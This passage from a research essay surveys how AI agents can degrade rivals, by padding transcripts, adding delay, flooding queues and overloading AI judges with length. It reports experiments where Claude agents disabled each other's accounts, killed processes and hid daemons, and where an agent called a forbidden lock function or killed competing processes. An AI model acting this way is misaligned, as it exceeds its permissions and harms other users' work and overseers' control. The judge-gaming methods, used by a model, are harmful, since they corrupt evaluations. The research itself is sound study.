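Suppose two negotiators send ten messages each, and each message contains 1,000 tokens of useful text. The transcript is 20,000 tokens long. If one side adds 3,000 irrelevant tokens to each of its messages, the transcript grows to 50,000 tokens.

If both models read the whole transcript, the padding affects both. Assume that the outcome depends on one hard question at the end, that the side with the right answer wins, and that a coin toss settles the matter if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a sender with accuracy p_s beats a recipient with accuracy p_r with probability

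0.5 + (p_s − p_r) / 2

Only the difference in accuracy matters. The table applies this formula to the maths results above, assuming that the padding lowers accuracy as much as the Shakespeare text did.

| Sender and recipient | Sender wins without padding | Sender wins with padding |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b against itself, both reading everything | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b against itself, sender reading only clean notes | 50.0% | 54.9% |
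| Gemini 3 Flash against gpt-oss-120b | 54.5% | 58.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b against Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5% | 41.9% |

When two equal models both read everything, the sender spends compute on the padding and gains nothing. The sender does gain if it keeps private notes, because it knows which parts are padding and can leave them out of its own input. A win rate of 54.9% corresponds to a lead of about 34 Elo points, nearly as much as making opponents forfeit a tenth of their games. The recipient can keep notes too, but it has to read the padding first to learn that nothing in it needs a reply.

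A sender also gains if its own model resists distraction, but hurts itself if its model is the more easily distracted one. Neither size nor training for reasoning reliably predicts which models resist. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to short logic puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B still solved every puzzle with 128 extra rules, while the larger DeepSeek-R1 14B solved only 65% with 64. A sender would have to test its own model and the recipient's to know whether padding would help.

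These percentages are illustrative. Real padding could do more harm if it contradicted earlier terms, or less if the recipient ignored it. It may also affect the accuracy of a judge that reads the transcript.

### Reciting the evidence first

Telling a model to try harder does little. When Xia and colleagues prompted GLM-4.7 to keep searching after it gave up or answered uncertainly, the rate of these failures fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Even when prompted for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b produced reasoning about half as long with Shakespeare text in its input as without it.

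Rechecking works better when the irrelevant text is removed first. Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma recheck reasoning it had produced with Shakespeare's plays in its input. Accuracy was 68.3% with the plays still there and 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% that Gemma scored on the problems alone. Fine-tuning a smaller model on inputs with irrelevant text restored the length of its reasoning but not all of its accuracy.

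Du and colleagues propose a simple way to remove the text: the model copies out the relevant passages, then answers the question in a fresh request containing only the question and those passages. On school maths with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained much less, at most 4 points on either of two sets of document questions. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, it gained 2.2 points on one set and nothing on the other.

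Recitation fails if the model copies the wrong passages. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar method and advises measuring the search for evidence separately from the final answer. Software can also check quotes against the source, as *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) does with exact text matching. This catches quotes that a model has spliced together from separate passages. The share of quotes that were spliced rose from 6% when the model had to report one relationship to 15% when it had to report four to seven.

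An opponent could exploit both weaknesses by making many claims at once or by planting near-copies of the true evidence. An exact match proves that a sentence is in the transcript, but not that it is true or still in force.

### Searching, trimming and summarising

A player can also keep the transcript in a file and search it when needed. Belcak and colleagues tested this on seven sets of tasks with long inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 1 to 31 points higher than when it read everything at once, and Claude Opus 4.5's change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. But *XL-DocBench* (2026) found that search can hurt when it misses a required page or returns distracting text. An opponent that can guess the search terms can write irrelevant passages that contain them.

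On long tasks such as repairing software, Belcak and colleagues had the two models compact their history at intervals ranging from a few thousand to 36,000 tokens. The change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points, and either model's accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 settings. The tests did not include an opponent trying to fill the history with useless text.

Xia and colleagues compared several methods of managing an agent's context, with a limit of 100 turns. These are Qwen3.5-397B's results on the difficult web searches.

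| Method | Correct | Gave up or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Give parts of the task to sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

All three methods raised accuracy, partly because the model kept working instead of giving up. But two of them left about a third of searches unanswered and used more than twice as many tool calls. In a match where a missing answer counts as a loss, or where time is short, a player might do better to accept an uncertain answer. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen, but GLM-4.7 did better with summaries.

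An opponent can exploit each method. If a model keeps only the latest turns, the opponent can push out an inconvenient fact by prolonging the exchange. If summaries are triggered by length, the opponent can decide when information gets lost, which it can't do when they are triggered by the number of turns. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can partly address both problems by keeping notes and searching earlier context windows for details the notes omit.

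A neutral party could instead write one summary for both sides. If neither side could keep private notes, this would remove the advantage the sender gets from them. None of these studies tests this. The summariser would have to read the padded transcript, so it could make the same mistakes as the players, and a rival could crowd the summary with minor claims. Players with access to the full transcript could correct omissions, and a cap on message length would limit the padding.

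## Slowing a rival down and interfering with its machine

Padding can make a model give a worse answer. In a fast game or a market, a good answer can also fail because it arrives too late. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments without sabotage, in which researchers changed the speed of a model or of the game. In other cases, programs took processor time from a rival, tied up its tools or killed its processes.

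### A faster copy that beats the original

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in Street Fighter, a fighting game that keeps running while the players decide. The researchers compressed a small Qwen2.5 model by storing and computing its numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster but, if taken far enough, less accurate. The original used 16 bits per number and took 349 milliseconds to respond. The compressed copies used 8 bits in some layers and 4 in the rest, and each played 40 matches against the original.

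| Layers cut to 4 bits | Response time | Matches won by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 29 of 40 |
| 20% | 207 ms | 31 of 40 |
| 30% | 200 ms | 32 of 40 |
| 40% | 192 ms | 25 of 40 |
| 60% | 178 ms | 5 of 40 |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0 of 40 |

The copy with no 4-bit layers best shows the effect of speed. Cutting a model from 16 bits to 8 loses almost no accuracy and doesn't improve its decisions, so this copy's 29 wins must have come mainly from speed. It could act about 57% more often than the original, and its score corresponds to a lead of about 168 Elo points. Forty matches are too few to rank the top three copies, but those further down the table clearly did much worse. They were faster still, but the extra speed didn't make up for their poor decisions.

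Each action in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so a model gains nothing by responding faster than that.

Kang and colleagues also tested trading, using one day's prices for two stocks. Their simulated exchange gave faster agents better prices, so the test assumed that speed helps and measured how much. A 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2% in the day when it took 1.3 seconds to respond, and an 8-bit version that took 0.8 seconds earned 23.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed, losing 3% when it took 619 milliseconds and between 7% and 13% when it took about 390. Delaying a model that trades badly might therefore reduce its losses.

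### Adding delay to one player

In the Street Fighter test, compression changed the model as well as its speed. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the delay. ROAR is a shooting game in which four characters fight until one is left, while a toxic zone closes in on them. A player's score, from 0 to 1, depends on how many opponents it defeats and how long it survives.

Qwen3.5 27B played against simple rule-based bots with its actions delayed by a fixed time. The game advanced every 250 milliseconds, and the model's character stood still whenever no new action had arrived. The last three columns also include other versions of the game.

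| Added delay | Score against bots | Opponents defeated per game | Survival time | Steps with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.63 | 242 s | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.34 | 0.48 | 226 s | 49% |
| 1 s | 0.21 | 0.08 | 195 s | 20% |
| 3 s | 0.16 | 0.00 | 136 s | 8% |

With one second of delay added, the model took about 1.2 seconds to respond, so it acted in one step out of five and stood still for the other four. When it acted, it responded to an outdated view of the game. Its shooting accuracy fell from 27% to 14%, and to 7% with three seconds added.

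A one-second delay therefore reduced the model's score by nearly half, and a three-second delay reduced it to 0.16. In a separate tournament at the same game speed, the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.13. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but it suggests that a few seconds of delay can lower a score about as much as replacing a good model with a weak one.

### Strong models when the game keeps running

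Most tests of game-playing models pause the game while the model thinks. Wang and colleagues ran the same four-player fights with and without the pause. In the live version below, the game advanced every 40 milliseconds. They had switched off extended reasoning for all the models. Leaving it on would have made the slow ones even slower.

| Model | Typical response time | Score with pauses | Score live |
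|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The two strongest models lost a combined 0.49 points, and the three weakest gained a combined 0.10, with each gain close to the margin of error. Most of the lost points therefore did not go to another model, but the gap between strong and weak models still narrowed. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemma shrank from 0.47 to 0.22, even though Gemma hardly played any better, and that change would matter under the relative scoring described earlier.

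Skill still mattered. Gemini was the slowest of the five models but came first in both versions, partly because the fastest models could barely hit a target. Greater speed is more likely to decide a contest between players of similar skill than to let a very weak player win.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme effect with newer models. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, scores progress from 0 to 100 in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The paper compared GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, with Jev, a model built to choose quickly from a list of options. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds to respond, compared with half a second for Jev.

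When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol averaged about 43.9 and Jev 28.3. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.5 and Jev 13.5. In Snake, for example, the snake moves every two-thirds of a second, so it takes more than twenty steps during a typical GPT-6.1-sol response.

These games have no rival AI player, so they measure how much delay lowers a player's score, not who would win a match. They do let us compare delaying a player with improving it. For an agent that sees only the game, doubling the game's speed is much like doubling the agent's response time, and this cut Jev's average score from 13.5 to 6.6. Pan and colleagues also improved Jev by having GPT-6.1-sol study its failures between games and write instructions for it. Two rounds of this raised its live score to 24.2 and cost about $24 in model fees. If the improved Jev lost the same share of its score at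 double speed, it would score about 11.8, which is less than the original Jev's 13.5 at normal speed.

The instructions also suggest a defence. A player can do its slow thinking before a match and rely on short rules during it, so that it has less thinking time for a rival to disrupt.

### When the first offer wins

In some contests, only the order of the answers matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals or building work from other agents. The buyers could compare offers before paying, but they took the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third.

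The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though the advantage was sometimes smaller. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a seller may gain more from answering faster than from improving its offer. The evidence for this is weaker if the competing offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a related test of list order, because the buyer then loses nothing by accepting the first one. In that case, the result would show only that speed decides between equal offers, which is still valuable to a seller whose rivals sell much the same thing.

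None of the sellers tried to slow a competitor, but they had an incentive to. If one seller replies in 2.0 seconds and another in 2.3, the slower one can reach the buyer first by replying 0.4 seconds sooner or by making its rival reply 0.4 seconds later.

### Why delay can replace improvement

When the outcome depends on the gap between two response times, a player can gain by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. In Street Fighter, responding in under 200 milliseconds brought no further gain, and compressing the model further destroyed its play. A player that had reached that limit could still gain from a slower rival. The first copy in the table won 29 of 40 matches against an opponent that was 127 milliseconds slower, so delaying an equally good rival by about that much should give a similar advantage.

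Delaying a rival also doesn't reduce the quality of a player's own play, whereas using a smaller or more compressed model to gain speed does so to some degree. And a player can slow a rival without knowing how to get better at the game.

As in the 2013 tournament, hindering one rival in a large field does little against the others, whereas a faster model has an advantage over every opponent it meets. The attacker also needs a way to reach the rival. Decoys and padding reach it through the text it reads, while programs that share a processor, network or server can slow each other without exchanging any text.

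### Thinking on the opponent's time

Chess engines have long been able to interfere with each other by accident. Many can "ponder", or guess the opponent's reply and work on the next move while the opponent's clock runs. This is harmless on separate computers, but if both engines share one processor core, the pondering engine takes processor time from the engine whose turn it is, while that engine's clock keeps running.

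Suppose each engine uses 60 minutes on its own clock, the operating system divides the core evenly, and half of the pondering is useful because the guess was right. The table shows how many useful minutes of full-speed computing each engine gets.

| Arrangement | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ponders | 60 | 60 |
| Only A ponders, separate cores | 90 | 60 |
| Only A ponders, shared core | 75 | 30 |
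| Both ponder, shared core | 45 | 45 |

Pondering gains A less computing on a shared core than on its own core, but it also slows B. A ends up with two and a half times as much useful computing as B, compared with one and a half times on separate cores. Most of A's advantage on the shared core comes from B's loss. Whether to ponder is a prisoner's dilemma, because each engine does better by pondering, but if both ponder, each gets 45 minutes of useful computing instead of 60.

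Humans designed pondering to use idle time, not to slow an opponent. It does harm when a tester runs both engines on a shared core, so testers usually switch pondering off or give each engine its own cores. An engine that learned its own settings from match results on a shared core would probably learn to ponder.

### Traps inside software patches

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, human designers tried to waste their rivals' computing time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed without human help. Each received the same programs with hidden security flaws and had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies.

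The rules let each system examine its rivals' repaired programs, so a patch gave opponents something to analyse, much as the distant stone in the 1997 tournament gave the other programs a board to store.

Shellphish, a hacking team based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built a system called Mechanical Phish that could add code to a patch that did nothing useful in the program but hindered anyone analysing it. Some of this code was meant to hang a rival's emulator, which is software that imitates a processor so that an analysis system can run an unfamiliar program under close observation. Emulators are rarely perfect, so a program can run normally on the real machine and get stuck in the emulator.

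Other added code was meant to multiply the analyst's work. Many of the competing systems used symbolic execution, which explores a program without choosing a particular input. At each point where the program's behaviour depends on the input, the analyst may have to follow both possibilities. Twenty such points in a row can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, separate paths. When the program runs on a real input, it follows only one of them. The defender can therefore create a huge amount of extra work for the analyst while its own program runs only a few extra instructions.

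Shellphish could add only a few of those instructions, because a system lost points if its patches made a program run slower or use more memory. An opponent could also abandon any analysis that ran past a time limit. It would then lose the time allowed for that analysis and whatever it might have learned about the program.

Mechanical Phish finished third, but the final ranking also reflects how well each system found flaws, wrote attacks and kept its own programs running. The case is therefore weak evidence that the traps had an effect, though it is strong evidence of intent. Humans chose the method and wrote the code, and the machine applied it automatically during the contest.

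### Flooding a market or a queue

Traders have a similar method, called quote stuffing. A trading program sends a huge number of orders and cancels almost all of them immediately. The exchange has to process each order and cancellation and report them to everyone who follows that market, and competitors' computers have to read the reports. The extra work can delay them all, but the sender can ignore the orders it knows are its own, just as a negotiator that pads a transcript can rely on its own clean notes.

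Suppose a competitor's computer can read 100,000 messages a second and a burst of 50,000 arrives almost at once. For a moment, it works from prices half a second old. In Kang and colleagues' simulated market, the response times of the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the larger model differed by half a second, and the faster version earned about 6 percentage points more in a day. Real high-speed traders compete over far shorter delays.

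The market-data company Nanex drew attention to such bursts after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Intent is hard to prove from the orders alone, because legitimate trading programs also cancel most of their orders as prices move. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, avoids part of this difficulty by treating orders that disrupt or delay a trading system as possible manipulation. When quote stuffing is deliberate, people design it and use programs to carry it out.

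AI agents can produce a similar flood even when delay is not their goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

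The models chose this behaviour themselves. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, and asking more often might have worked very well if only one agent had done it. Anthropic attributes the outcome to how alike the agents were. Copies of the same model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so no agent got ahead and the system clogged up for everyone.

### Agents that killed each other's processes

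The same publication describes open conflict between agents. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a piece of server software, each in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the software was on a fourth machine that all three could change. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

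All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for a competitor's processes and killed them. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other agents' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

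With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all the agents agreeing on how to stop. But most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up and refused to escalate. Agents that reached a truce often removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden.

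The stronger models often reached truces, but in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In a contest with a short deadline, a lockout could decide the result before the agent reverses it.

In this test, which Anthropic based on something it had seen in real use, the models chose to attack each other. Nobody instructed them to attack, and there was no prize or score. Incompatible instructions were enough to create a contest. The agents attacked each other's access to the one machine they had to share, and the work in progress on it. This did not reduce any agent's ability to think, because each ran on its own machine. Giving every agent a separate computer would not prevent such attacks if the task takes place somewhere they all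 share.

### A lock that freezes the rival for a minute

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent races an older program to extract data from the same service. The service's documentation mentions a hidden maintenance function that the agent has no permission to use. Calling it locks the database for 60 seconds and freezes the older program, leaving the agent to extract data alone.

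One short request stops the rival for a full minute. In a ten-minute race, a single call would use up a tenth of the rival's time, and ten calls in succession would stop it for the whole race, so the agent wouldn't need to extract data any faster to win.

In two related scenarios, the agent has less precise ways to interfere with other programs. In one, the agent and another program share a service that accepts, for example, 60 requests a minute in total. If the agent sends all 60 in the first second, the other program can't use the service until the next minute. In the other, the agent has to process a large file on a machine that is almost out of memory, and it can free memory by killing a competing process. In an example run, Gemini 3 Pro listed the running processes by memory use and killed several. It could instead have rewritten its own program to use less memory.

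The instructions in that last scenario pushed the model towards this by listing direct shutdowns among the usual ways of competing for scarce resources on the machine. The run shows that the model would act on such a hint, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do without one. Anthropic's agents received no comparable encouragement.

Huang and colleagues gave 13 models 20 versions of each scenario. They counted a failure only when the agent carried out the harmful act and a model monitoring it didn't notice. The failure rates are therefore a lower bound on how often models interfere, since they exclude cases where an agent froze its rival and was caught. The researchers also tested whether cheaper tests of a model's motives and abilities could predict the failures. Across the five scenarios about competition, the correlation between predictions and failures was 0.55, so the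 predictions accounted for about 30% of the variation between models and scenarios.

As in Anthropic's test, the model made the choice, but humans had built the lock, documented it and arranged the race. Neither experiment trained a model on the contest, so neither shows training discovering this kind of interference, the way selection did when it discovered the distant opening move in 1997. But training could easily reinforce it if an agent's reward depended on extracting more data than its rival.

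## Overloading an AI judge

The agents in the previous section slowed or blocked a rival. When a judge decides the result, a player can also try to make the judge worse at judging, which helps whichever side would otherwise lose. The simplest way is to give the judge more to read.

Length can affect the outcome of a contest in three ways. The judge may prefer longer answers, it may miss errors when it has a lot to check, or it may return no verdict, for example because the text doesn't fit in its context window. If there is no verdict, the default outcome decides the contest. Padding is a degradation strategy only when it makes the judge miss errors or fail to return a verdict, because exploiting a preference for length doesn't reduce what the judge can do.

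### Telling the effects apart

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a common measure of length bias: a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The result is positive for a judge that favors longer answers, but also for one that overlooks errors in long text, because that judge catches the errors in a short bad answer and misses those in a long one.

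*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) changes features unrelated to quality and treats any change in the verdict as bias rather than a failure of reasoning. That inference is less safe for length than for most other features, because padding a flawed answer can also hide the flaw from the judge.

To test only for a preference for length, an experimenter can pad a correct answer and ask the judge to compare it with the original. Neither version contains an error to miss, so a judge that keeps choosing the padded one must prefer longer answers. To test for overload, the experimenter can lengthen both answers equally, or lengthen the material they discuss. A preference for length then favours neither answer, so a drop in accuracy means that the judge is overloaded.

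Swapping the order of the answers also helps show whether a judge prefers the longer answer or can't tell the answers apart. A judge that prefers the longer answer should choose it in either position, while one that can't tell them apart may keep choosing the same position. Missing verdicts are easy to identify if the experimenter records them separately, but benchmarks often count them as wrong answers.

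### How strongly judges prefer longer answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. That difference is too small to overload a judge. The result also doesn't prove that the judges like length itself, because a longer summary may cover more of the article.

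*Judging the Judges* (2026) ran the padding test on five judges. Three favoured the padded version, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded version, at −0.12. All four of these judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured padding could also recognise real content.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared four ordinary language models with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One of the decision models was Jev, the fast model from the real-time games in the previous section. On the RM-Bench benchmark, Jev chose correctly 88.7% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate and 75.8% when the worse answer was more elaborate, a drop of 12.9 points. The other 13 decision models dropped by 15 to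 33 points.

In another of Subramanian's tests, five judges compared pairs of answers, and lengthening the worse answer changed only 1% to 6% of their verdicts. Judges may therefore respond more to detail and formatting than to the number of words, though the two tests used different questions.

### Judging documents of thousands of tokens

Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, along with expert judgments of them. The researchers split each dataset into four equal-sized groups by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) on each group.

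| Dataset | Median length in tokens | Accuracy from the shortest quarter to the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys (SurGE) | 35,949 | Generally fell |
| Formatted research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 9,610 | Generally fell |
| Plain-text research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 9,605 | Highest in the second quarter |
| Medical reviews (MA) | 4,516 | No clear pattern |
| Creative writing (WritingPreferenceBench) | 2,179 | Did not fall, and rose for some judges |
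| Long chains of reasoning (VerifyBench) | 1,693 | Generally fell |

Accuracy fell with length on only three of the six datasets, and one of those had the shortest texts. The two sets of research reports had almost the same median length, but accuracy varied with length differently in each. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task matters as well as the length. Judging creative writing depends on taste, for example, and judging medical reviews requires specialist knowledge.

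The comparison also can't separate length from difficulty, because the researchers grouped existing texts rather than lengthening any. On VerifyBench, where the judge decides whether a final answer is correct, harder problems probably produce longer reasoning. Giving judges a reference answer raised average accuracy there from 55% to 82%, even though it gave them more to read. This suggests that they struggled mainly with solving the problem, not with reading the text.

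Average accuracy across all models and settings was 56%. The benchmark marked a judge wrong if it declared a tie where the experts saw a winner, or if it gave no verdict, so a judge could score far below the 50% expected from picking winners at random. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the content of scientific surveys without extra guidance, so ties, missing verdicts or a consistent bias must explain part of that score.

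One example looks more like an attack. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge may have missed the gap in so much text, or it may have detected it and still rewarded the broad coverage. To find out, the researchers would have to score a shortened version with the same gap.

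### Irrelevant text and erratic scores

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a test framework called RobustJudge and tried it on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. They had a small language model repeatedly rewrite a flawed answer, guided by the service's scores, while keeping its errors. This alone didn't reliably raise the score. They then added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end and left the flawed part unchanged.

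The overall score moved between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the text grew, and reached about 8 at 2,000 characters. A second version of the service, PAI-Judge Plus, was more erratic. Its overall score dropped to about 1 at 1,005 characters and again at 1,585, then rose to about 8 at 2,000.

The added text seems to have disrupted the judge's scoring in some way other than through a steady preference for length or a full context window. A steady preference should raise the score as the text grows, and 2,000 characters is only about 500 tokens, too few to fill the window. The service's internal workings are secret and the researchers tested only one answer, so the cause is unclear.

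A player who added such text blindly might end up with a score of 1, but a player who could query the judge in advance could try many lengths and submit the version that scored best. Limiting how many trial scores a player can get would therefore help against this method, even if nobody understood why the scores changed.

### When a judge loses accuracy or rejects the input

Subramanian's comparison includes a cleaner test of overload, LongRewardBench, in which the judge reads a long context and then compares two responses to it. Most of the length is in the context that both responses share, so a preference for longer answers would not obviously explain a drop in accuracy as the context grows. The table shows accuracy by context size, with 41 to 59 items in each column.

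| Judge | About 4,000 tokens | About 8,000 | About 16,000 | About 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| d1-ultra | 76.3% | 66.1% | 39.6% | 19.5% |

Kev-4B, a small open decision model, did about as well as Opus on the shortest contexts and only slightly better than chance on the longest. If a contestant with the worse answer could lengthen Kev-4B's context from the shortest column to the longest, the contestant's chance of winning would rise from 22% to 44%. Doing the same with GPT-5.6 as the judge would gain almost nothing. Each column contains different items, though, so some of the decline may come from harder questions.

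The drop for d1-ultra has another cause. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, so it rejected many of the longer items, and the benchmark counted those as wrong. The next table, which covers the full set of 243 items, shows that its ranking depends heavily on that scoring choice. One column counts each missing verdict as half right, which is the average score from tossing a coin.

| Judge | Items without a verdict | Counted as wrong | Counted as half right | Left out |
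|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 27 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 86 | 45.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| d1-ultra | 92 | 45.9% | 64.8% | 73.8% |

d1-ultra finishes 25 points behind Jev if missing verdicts count as wrong, but 3 points ahead if they are left out, partly because leaving them out removes the longest items, on which most judges did worse. An organiser who needs a verdict on every item should count rejections as wrong, while one who can send long items to another judge needs the rejection rate and the accuracy on the remaining items separately.

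A contest can't just mark the judge wrong when a debate overfills the judge's context window, because the rules have to give the contestants a result. Counting the rejected debate as a draw would again favour the weaker side, which could overfill the window to get one. If one side wins by default, that side has a reason to overfill the window every time. Both incentives would disappear if each side had its own allowance and lost by exceeding it. With a shared limit, one debater could use nearly all the space and leave its opponent to go over.

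### Debates before weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate between language models. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between them. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

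The researchers measured the effect of length with a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the number of words. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, and it favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. This looks like a preference for length rather than overload, since 300 words would not strain the model.

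Khan and colleagues also varied the number of debate rounds from one to six. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became much less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Extra rounds lengthen both sides' arguments equally, so a preference for length doesn't explain the weaker judge's decline. Overload could explain it, but six rounds would contain at most 1,800 words, and each round also brought new arguments. They suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the rounds went on.

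More text didn't always hurt judges' accuracy. When a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, judges became more accurate with extra rounds. Advisers assigned the wrong answer became less persuasive over time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant decline), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

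The human and AI figures are hard to compare because the AI judges began with far more correct answers and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a general belief about the topic that was true in half the cases. From a starting accuracy of 50% to 54%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, while the other three commercial models changed by less than 2.

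Every debate had the same word limit, so the study doesn't measure the effect of length. But Gemma's result shows that 600 words of argument can reduce a weak judge to guessing. Against such a judge, a debater might gain more by making its argument confusing than by making it longer.

### Equal word limits

Khan and colleagues limited the effect of length by asking debaters for 100 words and discarding any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The request alone wasn't enough because Claude sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. The filter still allowed one argument to be more than twice as long as the other, about the same ratio as between the 200-word and 100-word players in their tournament.

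Equal length limits reduce the advantage from a judge's preference for length, but they prevent overload only if they are low enough. Two debaters using 15,000 tokens each would nearly fill a 32,000-token context window. An organiser could test the judge on transcripts of increasing length, then choose limits that keep the whole debate below the length at which the judge's accuracy falls.

### Length-controlled win rates

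Instead of restricting the answers, an organiser can correct the scores afterwards. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced this method for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a regression that predicts each verdict from the model's general advantage, the difference in length and the particular question. In simplified form,

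log(p / (1 − p)) = advantage + φ × tanh(d / s) + question

where p is the probability that the judge chooses the model's answer, d is how much longer that answer is, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off, so an extra 1,000 words matters less when the difference is already large. To get the corrected win rate, the organiser sets d to zero and recalculates p.

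In a made-up example that leaves out the term for the question, a model's advantage is −0.2 and its longer answers add 0.6. The model wins 60% of its comparisons, but the regression predicts it would win only 45% with answers of equal length.

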